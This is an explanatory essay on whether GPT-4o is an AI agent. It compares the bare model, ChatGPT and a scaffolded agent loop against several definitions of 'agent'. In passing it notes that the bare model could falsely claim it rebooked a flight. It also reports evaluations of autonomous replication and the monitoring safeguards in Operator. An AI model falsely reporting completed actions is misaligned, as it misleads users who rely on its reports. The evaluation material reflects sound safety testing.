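# Is GPT-4o an AI agent? What "agency" should mean when AI systems are classified

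## What GPT-4o is and why its status is disputed

GPT-4o is a large language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to continue the input it receives. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released it on May 13, 2024. Writers on AI disagree about whether such a system is an "AI agent", roughly something that acts, or just software that answers when asked. Much of the disagreement depends on facts about what GPT-4o takes in, what it outputs and what other software does with that output.

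The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI's release announcement, describes a model that accepts any mix of text, audio, images and video and produces any mix of text, audio and images. Voice conversations with ChatGPT previously passed through three separate models. One turned speech into text, one wrote the reply, and one turned the reply into speech, so tone of voice and background noise never reached the model that wrote the reply. GPT-4o does all three steps in a single network and responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person does in conversation.

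On launch day, OpenAI gave developers narrower access to GPT-4o, with only text and image input and text output. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page for developers uses the plain name "GPT-4o" for a model with this same combination and marks audio and video as unsupported. *OmniVox* (2025), a study of emotion recognition, had to use a separate audio checkpoint because the standard GPT-4o endpoint did not accept recordings. ChatGPT's voice and image features also run on models that have a similar base to the text model but differ from it, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

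### How GPT-4o produces an answer

GPT-4o processes text in units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates that a token averages about four characters in English, so "Move my Thursday flight to Friday" is roughly eight tokens.

The model processes the whole sequence and computes a weight for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token, with higher-weighted tokens more likely to be drawn, according to a workshop from the Global AI Community, a network of developer groups. The same request can therefore produce different wording each time. The chosen token is added to the end of the sequence, and the model runs again. If the first token is "I", the second pass starts from the request plus "I" and might yield "can". The process ends when the model produces a special stop token or reaches a length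 limit, which for GPT-4o is at most 16,384 output tokens. Each response includes a label for why it ended, and OpenAI's possible values include a natural stop and the length limit.

The technical word for this is "autoregressive", and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety documentation for the model, opens with it. In symbols, for an input x and output tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

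One pass through the network computes each factor. All the information the model can use is in x or in the network's fixed parameters, which reflect data up to October 2023. Neither includes information about a flight somebody booked last week, unless a person or a program adds it to x.

Bare GPT-4o is the model called once, with no tools, through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other programs use to send requests to the model. It takes one input and returns one output.

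GPT-4o computes only when a request arrives. Between requests, no process is running that could track an approaching date.

GPT-4o also keeps no memory between calls. OpenAI's *Conversation state* guide describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, a developer must either resend the earlier messages or have OpenAI store them. Even if OpenAI stores them, the model receives them as input with each new request, and OpenAI bills for them every time.

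GPT-4o also executes nothing, although it supports a feature that looks like execution. A developer can attach a list of functions to a request, for instance one that changes a booking. The model may then return a tool call, which is structured output containing the name of a function and the values to run it with. OpenAI writes in its *Function calling* guide that the model "may decide" it needs a tool. Mechanically, the decision is the same next-token procedure that produces the model's sentences. The developer's application runs the function and sends the result back in a second request. If nobody has written that part of the application, the booking doesn't change.

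### Release and availability

OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-4o on the day it announced the model, and issued three dated versions, or snapshots, from May, August and November 2024. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after paying users objected that they needed more time and preferred its warmth. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT a second and final time, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The retirement took effect on February 13, but Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that users build within ChatGPT.

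OpenAI has retired GPT-4o more slowly in the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company shut down the separate version that tracked ChatGPT on February 17, 2026, and it lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 snapshot. On October 14, OpenAI gave notice that the other two snapshots, from August and November 2024, will stop working on January 14, 2027. As of early December 2026, developers have about six weeks left to rerun experiments on them. Nobody can rerun an experiment on ChatGPT as it stood with GPT-4o in late 2024, because only descriptions and old test results remain.

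### One request, three configurations

Suppose a traveller types "move my Thursday flight to Friday". What comes back depends on what surrounds the model.

Bare GPT-4o returns text, most likely an explanation that it has no access to the booking and a suggestion to use the airline's website. It may ask for a flight number, but the traveller's answer would arrive as a new request, which would not include the first one unless somebody sent it again. It could also return "Done, you're now flying on Friday," which would be false because the booking would still be for Thursday.

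ChatGPT with GPT-4o, meaning the chat product in late 2024, adds a conversation history, custom instructions that the user writes once, and web search. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, a database of deployed AI agents, describe the product in much the same way, and used it as a yardstick for which other systems to admit. For the flight, it can look up the airline's change fee, list Friday departures, take account of an earlier message about hating early starts, and draft an email to the airline. Then the turn is over and the traveller makes the change. (The name is a trap. On a developer page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* is the version of the model that ChatGPT used, which developers could call directly. Casper and colleagues mean the product.)

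GPT-4o in an agent loop is the setup in which the flight actually moves. A developer writes a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and repeated calls, and connects it to the airline's booking system. Say it offers three functions: find a booking, search for flights, change a booking. The exchange could run like this:

1. The scaffold sends the traveller's request and the list of functions. GPT-4o returns a tool call to find Thursday's booking.
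2. The scaffold runs the search, adds the booking to the record and sends the whole record back. GPT-4o returns a tool call to search for Friday flights on the same route.
3. The scaffold returns three departures. GPT-4o returns a tool call to change the booking to the 9:40.
4. The scaffold makes the change in the airline's system and sends back the confirmation. GPT-4o returns an ordinary sentence telling the traveller about the new flight. The sentence contains no tool call, so the scaffold displays it and stops.

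The loop can be simple. An example from Deno, which makes software for running JavaScript programs, uses about two dozen lines of code to call GPT-4o, run any tool calls it returns, append the results and call it again, until a reply contains no tool calls.

Each of the four model calls in the flight example is stateless, just like a call made without a scaffold. The fourth call includes the booking only because the scaffold sent it again. But the developer wrote only the functions and the loop, not the sequence "find, search, change". The model's outputs determined which function ran, with what values, and when to stop. People who focus on the statelessness tend to see a text predictor with some software around it, while those who focus on how the model's outputs directed the process tend to see something acting.

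OpenAI's own wording describes the agent as something built on GPT-4o. In the system card, the company reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, ran "a GPT-4o-based simple LLM agent" on 86 multi-step tasks, where "LLM" is short for large language model. Running a model in a loop does not guarantee that it will complete its tasks. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o tools and tested whether it could replicate and adapt autonomously, it succeeded in none of 100 trials, though it often managed individual steps such as logging into a remote machine. These results measure competence, and low scores do not by themselves show that a system is not an agent.

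### The dispute

One can argue that GPT-4o is an agent because it takes in text and images and produces output that depends on them. This argument relies on defining an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which is close to the standard textbook definition.

Someone who denies that GPT-4o is an agent can argue that agents act by themselves, whereas GPT-4o does nothing until a person or a program calls it and carries nothing out afterwards.

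The facts in both arguments are true of bare GPT-4o. The arguments differ in their opening sentences, over what "agent" means, so no further test of the model would settle the dispute. If producing a text reply counts as "acting", the first argument's definition covers nearly any program that returns a result. "By itself", in the second, can mean at least three things. If it means without a request, the agent loop fails along with the bare model, because the traveller's message started it, but so does a human travel agent who waits for the phone to ring. If it means that the system carries out the steps, the loop passes and the bare model fails. If it means that nobody approves each step, the verdict on the loop depends on whether the scaffold pauses to ask the traveller before it changes the booking.

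The claim that GPT-4o "lacks agency" has the same problem. Agency is the property that makes something an agent under a given definition, so the claim is incomplete without a definition. If an agent is anything that turns input into output that depends on it, bare GPT-4o has agency. If an agent must carry out its own steps, bare GPT-4o lacks agency, but GPT-4o in an agent loop has it, provided the loop counts as one system. The network is the same in every case. Saying that GPT-4o is not an agent because it lacks agency therefore restates the conclusion without supplying the definition.

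Casper and colleagues write that no definition of "agent" is widely accepted. They trace the debate over artificial agency from the cybernetics of the 1940s through software engineering, reinforcement learning and philosophy. Because the word itself is disputed, a claim that GPT-4o is or is not an agent is meaningful only if it comes with a definition.

Two related terms, "agentic" and "autonomy", are easier to define. "Agentic" means having agency to some degree, so one system can be more agentic than another even when people disagree about which of them is an agent. Autonomy is how far a system operates without human direction or approval at each step. It can vary while the model, tools and task stay the same. For example, a flight loop that needs the user's approval before the third tool call, which pays $60 to change to the 9:40, has less autonomy than one that pays without approval.

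A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts. In the flight example, the traveller is the principal if the traveller runs the software. If the airline runs it, the principal is less clear, because the traveller still types the request but the airline wrote the instructions, chose the functions, and may prefer the Friday flight with the higher change fee.

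## Deciding what is being classified: the model, the chat product or the larger system

*Building agents*, OpenAI's guide for developers, does not really count a chatbot that answers questions as an agent, but it does count a system that connects to other systems and takes action on the user's input. By that definition, GPT-4o, with no change to its parameters, is part of an agent if a developer connects it to a booking system but not if they connect it to a chat window. Anyone classifying GPT-4o therefore has to specify first whether they mean the model, the chat product or the larger system.

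### The agent loop, part by part

Every step worked in the earlier flight example, but the division of labour is easier to see when one fails. Suppose the scaffold has already found the traveller's booking and three Friday departures, but the 9:40 sells out before the change goes through.

| Stage | What happens | Part responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The scaffold sends the traveller's request, the record so far and the list of functions | Traveller and scaffold |
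| Model output | GPT-4o produces a tool call: change the booking to the 9:40 | GPT-4o |
| Execution | The scaffold submits the change, and the airline rejects it as sold out | Scaffold and airline |
| Result returned | The scaffold adds the rejection to the record and sends everything back | Scaffold |
| Next call | GPT-4o produces a new tool call, for the 11:15 | GPT-4o |
| Second execution | The airline accepts the change, and the scaffold returns the confirmation | Scaffold and airline |
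| Stopping rule | GPT-4o produces a sentence with no tool call, so the scaffold displays it and ends the run | GPT-4o and scaffold |

The memory is in the record that the scaffold resends, so the developer also controls what is left out of it. A long run can exceed the amount of text the model accepts. If the scaffold then cuts the traveller's remark about hating early starts, the next tool call may well be for the 6:15.

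The scaffold and the airline's system supply the action. The scaffold also supplies persistence, meaning the task continues after a step ends. If the scaffold crashes just after the rejection, no process inside GPT-4o resumes the task.

A person or program that calls GPT-4o directly has to supply the memory, carry out any actions and keep the task going. When GPT-4o runs in ChatGPT, the product supplies the memory, but the user still has to keep the task going by typing the next message.

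### Function calling

Function calling lets GPT-4o request actions for the scaffold to run. The developer gives each function a name, an explanation of its purpose and a specification of the values it takes. OpenAI inserts these descriptions into the system message, the instructions that precede the user's text, in a syntax it has trained the model on. The scaffold returns each result as text, which can be an error code, and uses an identifier on each call to match results to requests.

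By default, the model's output determines whether to call a function and which one. Developers can override this with settings that require at least one call, force a particular function, or rule out calls altogether. If the developer forces the function that changes a booking, GPT-4o only fills in the values, such as the flight number. OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model supply values that the program already has, and to merge functions that always run in sequence. Each of these choices moves a decision from the model into ordinary code, so two products that both "use GPT-4o with function calling" can differ greatly in how much GPT-4o's output determines.

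The definition of bare GPT-4o has to exclude tools as well as repeated calls, because what looks like a single call to the model can include tool use. OpenAI's own servers run most of its built-in tools, such as web search, and add the results to the conversation. The developer sends one request and receives an answer that already reflects the search. Computer use is an exception, because the developer's software performs each suggested click and sends back a screenshot.

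### Whose action is it?

"An LLM cannot act; it can only produce text," writes Weber (2026) in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a survey of 22 systems. The surrounding system executes the calls and holds the function code and the credentials. On this view, that system, rather than the model, moved the traveller to the 11:15. This argument is strong because it attributes the change to the part that has the power to make it. If the airline cancelled the scaffold's password, GPT-4o could not move a booking whatever it output, while another model in a scaffold with a working password could do so immediately.

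But if only the system that executes a change counts as making it, the scaffold did not change the booking either. It sent a message to the airline's computer, which made the change. Giving instructions that others reliably carry out is an ordinary way of acting. When a human travel agent phones the airline and a clerk enters the change, we still say that the travel agent moved the flight.

The case for the model starts with the choice of flight, which GPT-4o's output determined. The scaffold would have submitted a call for either the 6:15 or the 11:15. Training can also strengthen the model's contribution without changing the scaffold, because it changes the model's weights. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers have been using reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for successful outcomes, to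 make models more "agentic", or capable of taking many sequential actions towards completing a task.

METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) provides some evidence on how much the choice of scaffold matters. METR ran two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, in its own default scaffolds and in the specialised coding scaffolds that the models' developers sell. One of the default scaffolds just has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. The models did no better in the specialised scaffolds. This suggests that the skill comes mainly from the model and that one competent scaffold can replace another. But every scaffold in the comparison supplied tools and a working loop, so the result gives no reason to think that the models could have done the tasks without a scaffold.

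The remaining option is to attribute agency to the whole system. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". Its harness, another word for scaffold, constructs prompts, calls tools, manages state and keeps the loop running without a person guiding each step. Kwa and colleagues likewise describe an AI agent as a model and a scaffold, and OpenAI's software kit for building agents defines one as a model with instructions and tools. The best argument for this view is that no single component chooses a step, carries it out and continues afterwards, but the assembled system does all three.

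It is hard to decide where the larger system ends, because the airline's booking computer and the traveller were just as necessary as the scaffold. One workable boundary includes the parts that the operator assembled and can replace, and excludes services that the operator only uses. By that rule, the airline's computer is outside the system if the traveller runs the software, but arguably inside if the airline runs it. The boundary is therefore partly a convention, and anyone who classifies the system should say where they drew it.

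For any definition that requires a system to carry out its own steps, the whole is the right unit. GPT-4o is then a component of an agent, and an important one, since an investigator who wanted to know why the system picked the 11:15 would look mainly at the model and its input. An investigator who wanted to know why it could spend the traveller's money would look at the scaffold. (The claim that a model only plays an agent is about its goals, and doesn't depend on who executes the calls.)

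The answer changes under a less demanding definition. Weber goes on to define an AI agent as a prompt-and-response component, with or without tools. A single GPT-4o call with an instruction attached meets that definition, even though Weber holds that the model inside it cannot act. Weber also identifies the agent by its prompt and treats the model as interchangeable in principle, so a flight-booking agent would remain the same agent after its developer replaced GPT-4o with a newer model.

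### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator, a product that carries out tasks on websites, as a research preview on January 23, 2025. It ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent (CUA). InfoQ (2025), a trade publication for software developers, described CUA as derived from GPT-4o and further trained to work with buttons and menus. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) says more loosely that CUA "combines GPT‑4o's vision capabilities with advanced reasoning through reinforcement learning". That leaves open whether OpenAI started from GPT-4o's weights, although InfoQ's reading is natural. Either way, CUA is a separately trained model, so Operator was not GPT-4o in an agent loop, and its results are not GPT-4o's.

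The loop is the same as in the flight example, except that the model works with a screen instead of a list of booking functions. Operator adds a screenshot to the model's input, CUA produces some reasoning and then a click, a scroll or some typing, and the software returns a new screenshot. This repeats until CUA's output indicates that the task is complete or that the user is needed. OpenAI trained CUA to ask for confirmation before it finalises a task with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email.

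CUA completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of operating a full computer, where people complete 72.4%. On WebArena, which uses copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites, it completed 58.1%, against 78.2% for people. Its success depended heavily on the prompt. When OpenAI asked CUA to find a London concert hall for a given date and budget, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the prompt included exact hours and a hint to check the site's filters, and in three of ten without them.

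On July 17, 2025, OpenAI added this kind of action to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the new mode combined Operator with deep research, a feature that searches the web and writes reports. Its virtual computer had a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal for running commands, and it could read from connected apps such as Gmail. Given the flight request, it could open the airline's website, hand the browser to the traveller for the login, fill in the change form and ask permission before paying the $60. Users could also set a completed task to recur, such as a metrics report every Monday morning. A scheduler starts each later run, so the task continues without new prompts from the user.

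OpenAI called this release the first time users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web, which dates the change in the product quite precisely.

### How well GPT-4o performed in a loop

At METR, Kwa and colleagues ran the GPT-4o model in an agent loop. They used a basic scaffold that let the model run Python code and commands in Bash, a text interface to a computer. The model produced one command at a time, and the scaffold executed it and returned the output. The run ended when the model submitted an answer or reached a usage limit.

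The test had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the researchers attempted each about eight times per model. The tasks ranged from picking out the right file, which takes a person seconds, to engineering projects that take many hours. For the 66 shortest tasks, a simple prompt replaced the full scaffold. Skilled people made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, so that the researchers could rate each task by how long a person needs. They then fitted a curve for each model:

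P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, so h is the model's "50% time horizon".

METR estimated GPT-4o's 50% horizon at about nine minutes and its 80% horizon at about two. Together these figures imply roughly a 15% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and changed some of the testing software, and the estimates for GPT-4o fell to about six minutes and just under one minute. A horizon describes the difficulty of tasks in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not measure how long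 a system can run unattended.

In the transcripts, GPT-4o recovered from its own mistakes more often than earlier models, which tended to repeat a failed command. But in one run it wrote a script into a file one line at a time, with a separate command for each line. In another, it had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972, but it wrote code to find the tallest one completed that year.

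Kwa and colleagues also gave GPT-4o six real jobs from one of METR's own software projects. The project's maintainers scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning they could accept it unchanged. GPT-4o averaged 0.35 over five attempts at fixing a step that failed with a missing-file error. A maintainer had fixed the problem in five minutes, while an outside contractor needed 81 minutes. On the other five jobs, GPT-4o scored zero or very close to it. One of those jobs required only simple comments in ten files, and the other two models tested also failed it.

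These figures are now historical. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of probably at least 16 hours on the enlarged set. That is about 160 times GPT-4o's six minutes, but the comparison is rough because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such horizons greatly overstate what AI does in real work, which is messier than a benchmark. GPT-4o's low marks on METR's own project are consistent with that argument, although the project included only six jobs.

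Whatever its exact size, the gap is one of competence. Suppose an agent is defined as a system that selects and carries out its own steps. In METR's scaffold, GPT-4o chose commands, received the results, chose again and decided when to submit. A system with a 16-hour horizon does the same things far better, so if it is an agent under this definition, the system with GPT-4o was one too. A much stronger model than GPT-4o, called once with no tools, would not be an agent under this definition because it carries out no steps.

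Agency and competence are harder to separate under other definitions. If "agentic" means capable of many sequential actions towards completing a task, as Kwa and colleagues use the word, then being agentic partly depends on competence, and GPT-4o in a loop was only weakly agentic. But a model can evidently be better at the work and still need more help from its scaffold to behave like an agent. Kwa and colleagues gave o1, a later OpenAI model, a different scaffold because it seemed to struggle with tool use, with responding to feedback and with "generally acting as an agent". The new scaffold asked o1 for several candidate commands at each step, had it score them, and ran the best. In that setup o1 reached a horizon of about 39 minutes, four times GPT-4o's.

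### Errors from naming the wrong unit

A common mistake is to test a model and report the result as a fact about a product. OpenAI trained some of Operator's safeguards into its model, CUA, such as refusing certain tasks and asking for confirmation. Other safeguards were part of Operator itself, including a list of blocked websites and a second model that paused the run when it detected suspicious content on the screen. A test of CUA alone would miss these and could easily make Operator seem more dangerous than it was. Testing only the model can also make a product seem safer than it is. GPT-4o on its own might answer a thousand travel questions harmlessly, but that would be little evidence that a flight-booking loop with access to the traveller's credit card is safe.

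People can also credit a product's result to the wrong part of it. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing spreadsheets, OpenAI reported 16.81% for GPT-4o and 35.27% for ChatGPT agent in the same software environment. The difference can't be credited solely to turning GPT-4o into an agent, because ChatGPT agent used a different model as well as different tools. Comparing two versions of ChatGPT agent is cleaner. Its score rose to 45.54% when it could edit the spreadsheet files directly. GPT-4o's score also depends on the setup. The benchmark's creators, who used Excel on Windows, reported 18.35%.

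Product names can mislead because they stay the same when the underlying models change. By July 2025, OpenAI was describing the model in Operator as "o3‑powered", after another of its models, so a statement made about Operator in January may have been false by then. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, the database that Casper and colleagues started, raises a similar problem by listing GPT-4o among the available models, alongside GPT-5.1. The list probably covers ChatGPT as a whole, but a reader could take it as evidence that GPT-4o runs the agent. The entry also describes a memory feature that draws on past chats, but states elsewhere that OpenAI disabled memory for the agent at launch.

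Failures can be misread in the same way. GPT-4o succeeded in none of 100 autonomous replication trials, but those trials tested it with only one set of tools and one scaffold. The result applies to that particular system and doesn't show that the model can't act autonomously.

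## Choosing a definition of "agent"

Two people who agree that they are classifying GPT-4o in an agent loop, and agree on where the loop ends, can still disagree about whether it is an agent. Computer scientists, lawyers and software companies need the word for different purposes. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions and suspected that each grew out of the examples its writer had in mind. A definition written to help students design programs may therefore be useless to an airline that wants to know which software it can trust with bookings.

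### Perceiving and acting

The broad textbook definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, an agent is anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through actuators. For software, keystrokes, files and network packets count as perceptions, and displaying something on a screen counts as an action. Russell, Norvig and Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, write an agent's behaviour as a function:

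f : P* → A

P* is the set of possible input histories, and A is the set of actions. Bare GPT-4o easily meets the definition, with the request as the history and the reply as the action, although random sampling means the same history can lead to different replies. ChatGPT with GPT-4o and GPT-4o in an agent loop also meet it, with longer histories.

Russell and Norvig recognise that this definition is broad. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand it. They offer the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents. Anyone who cites the textbook to prove that GPT-4o is an agent is using the definition for a purpose Russell and Norvig explicitly rejected.

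This definition is mainly a tool for designing systems. The designer lists what the system can perceive, what it can do and how to score the results, then looks for the function that scores best.

(The same chapter treats autonomy as a separate matter. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions, which is a different idea from working without human approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set seven definitions side by side and call autonomy a key property of all of them. The wording of Russell and Norvig's definition doesn't bear that out.)

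*Agents*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an even wider definition. It does not require perception, only that something act in an environment. Its examples include the wind, gravity and a lamp.

### Acting over time

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that separates agents from ordinary programs. They objected that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program meets Russell and Norvig's condition. They define an "autonomous agent" as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must affect what it senses later, and it should not need anyone else to supply its input or use its output. A system can qualify even if a person designed its agenda.

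Their standard example of a program that isn't an agent is a payroll program. Its output doesn't normally affect what it reads next, and after one run it "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. Bare GPT-4o fails for the same reasons. Each token it produces does become input for the next pass, but nothing outside the model changes between passes, and the process ends with the reply. A program that adds up a column of figures also feeds its running total back into the next step, so if such feedback were enough, the payroll program would be an agent.

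ChatGPT with GPT-4o is harder to classify. Its replies shape the user's next message and its search queries determine which results come back, but it does nothing between messages and depends on the user to continue, so on balance it fails. GPT-4o in an agent loop passes while it runs. When its attempt to book the 9:40 was rejected, the rejection became input and its next tool call was for the 11:15. A run that ends can still qualify, since Franklin and Graesser expect a software agent to run until it stops itself.

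Whether a system counts as an agent can change even when its software doesn't. They argue that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a dark room. By the same reasoning, a flight loop would stop being an agent if all its booking functions stopped responding. Programs that do the same task can also be classified differently. A spell checker that runs on request is typically not an agent, but one that watches a person type and corrects errors as they appear might be.

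### Weak and strong agency

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the research field, describe two usages. Their "weak notion" covers systems with four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, possibly including people, through some kind of language
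- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals and doesn't only respond

Bare GPT-4o lacks at least autonomy and pro-activeness. ChatGPT with GPT-4o has plenty of social ability, but it reacts only when a message arrives and rarely takes initiative beyond choosing to run a search.

The loop has the first three properties during a run, and the fourth is debatable. It tried the 11:15 without further instructions when the 9:40 sold out, which looks like initiative. But Wooldridge and Jennings open their survey with an imagined assistant that learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper and, "without prompting", starts looking into travel. The flight loop started only when the traveller asked. To match that assistant, it would need something like a scaffold that monitors the traveller's calendar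 and calls GPT-4o when a meeting moves. So the loop probably fits the wording of the weak notion, but it does less on its own than the assistant in the example.

The "stronger notion" adds that people conceive of the system, or build it, in terms they normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. On its own, this condition is very easy to meet. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who points out that one can coherently treat a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. But this "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical explanation. Mental vocabulary becomes useful when a system is too complicated for the mechanical explanation to be practical. It may be useful for the loop, if "it is trying to get the traveller onto a Friday flight" predicts the next tool call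 better than any other description we have. That would not be enough to satisfy definitions that require real intention or a self.

### Reward and authority

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner in a training problem. It observes an environment, acts, receives a number called a reward, and repeats. It needs a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total reward over T steps as large as possible:

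maximise over π: E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) summarises the conditions for an agent given by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook. The agent has goals about the state of its environment, can sense that state to some extent, can take actions that affect it, and should learn from its own experience.

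All three configurations fail this definition, because GPT-4o receives no reward while people use it and its parameters stay fixed. The loop can use the airline's rejection for the rest of the run, but the next traveller's run starts without it. A model can still meet the definition during training, if a developer scores its outputs and adjusts its parameters to raise the scores, even if people later use it only to answer questions. Researchers often keep calling a trained system an agent after the learning stops. On that looser usage, GPT-4o's status depends on how OpenAI trained it, which a user can't observe. The definition is meant to state a learning problem precisely, so these results don't count against it.

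In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for a principal, as an attorney does for a client or a company director for the shareholders. This sense is much older than computing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that agency law regulates the scope of the agent's authority, the information it must disclose, its duty of loyalty and its power to delegate to subagents. Franklin and Graesser note that this sense presupposes the sense of an agent as one who acts, since whoever acts in place of another must be able to act.

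Bare GPT-4o has no authority and could not exercise any. ChatGPT with GPT-4o drafts an email to the airline, but the traveller sends it. The loop qualifies if the traveller gave it a login and told it to change the flight. If a thief runs the same model and scaffold with a stolen password, the loop has no authority from the traveller. Even when the traveller has given permission to move the flight, that permission may not cover the $60 fee.

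Delegation is therefore a relationship, which testing the software cannot reveal. Bent describes an advocacy group's attempt to distinguish "agentiality", how far a user has actually authorised a system to represent them, from "agenticity", how adaptably a system achieves complex goals with little supervision. Whether a program can be an agent in the full legal sense is a further question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the common law of agency a valuable framework for analysing AI agents, but this does not imply that software can owe anyone loyalty.

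### What developers mean

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the developer's code fixes the path that models and tools follow, whereas in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The guide later describes agents more simply as typically just language models using tools in a loop, guided by feedback from the environment.

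GPT-4o in an agent loop meets the definition because the developer wrote the functions but did not set their order. If the developer instead hard-coded the sequence "find, search, change" and used GPT-4o only to read the date and pick a departure, the system would be a workflow, though the traveller might not notice the difference. GPT-4o on its own does not meet the definition. ChatGPT with GPT-4o resembles what Anthropic calls an "augmented LLM", a model with search or memory attached, which is a building block for agents. It comes close to being an agent when it runs a second search because of what the first one returned, all within one turn.

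In its guide, Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows to help developers decide what to build. Agents suit problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but they cost more and their errors can compound. Anthropic considers a single well-prepared model call enough for many applications. It calls both workflows and agents "agentic systems", so a workflow can be agentic without being an agent.

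Definitions of "agent" that sound similar, such as LangChain's and Anthropic's, can lead to different classifications of the same system. Bent quotes LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, as defining an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow. A help desk where a model sorts each message into refunds or technical problems, and ordinary code does the rest, arguably meets this definition because the model decides where control goes next. Anthropic lists this design, called routing, among its workflows.

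OpenAI has at least two conflicting definitions. OpenAI's *Agents*, a documentation page for its software kit for building agents (the Agents SDK), describes an agent as a language model configured with instructions, tools and some optional behaviour. Tools are optional despite this description, because the table of settings marks only a name and instructions as required. One example agent has no tools and is told to be concise, then asked to explain a programming concept. A developer can therefore make GPT-4o an agent in this sense by giving it a name and one line of instructions.

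OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and excludes simple chatbots and single-turn language models. The model must manage the steps, recognise when the task is complete and choose among tools as the situation changes. So the program that explains quines is an agent under the definition in OpenAI's documentation but not under the one in its guide. The loop meets both definitions. ChatGPT with GPT-4o meets the documentation's definition, because it has instructions and a search tool, but mostly doesn't meet the guide's.

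This is understandable, because the SDK uses "Agent" as a short name for an object in code, while the guide advises product teams on which projects justify the trouble of building an agent. Problems start when somebody uses the name from the code to describe a product.

Weber's is the widest of the developers' definitions. It counts any prompt-and-response component as an agent, so even bare GPT-4o with an instruction qualifies. Weber acknowledges that others require tool use, planning or some control over the flow of execution, and concedes that "LLM agent" would be more precise. Weber wants to describe very different applications in one vocabulary, for instance by counting how many agent calls each makes per task, and this requires a small, uniform unit. ChatGPT with GPT-4o contains at least one such unit, and the loop calls the same one repeatedly.

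### The thermostat

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Because it is simple to understand, it is a good test case for what a definition of "agent" requires.

| Condition for being an agent | Bare GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | GPT-4o in an agent loop | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives and acts on an environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
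| Pursues an agenda over time and affects what it later senses | No | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| Has the four properties of the weak notion | No | No | Probably | No |
| Learns from reward while in use | No | No | No | No |
| Acts with a principal's authority | No | No | If authorised | Only loosely |
| Language model directs its own process and tool use | No | Borderline | Yes | No |
| Language model with a name and instructions | Once configured | Yes | Yes | No |
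| Prompt-and-response component | Yes | Contains one | Contains one | No |

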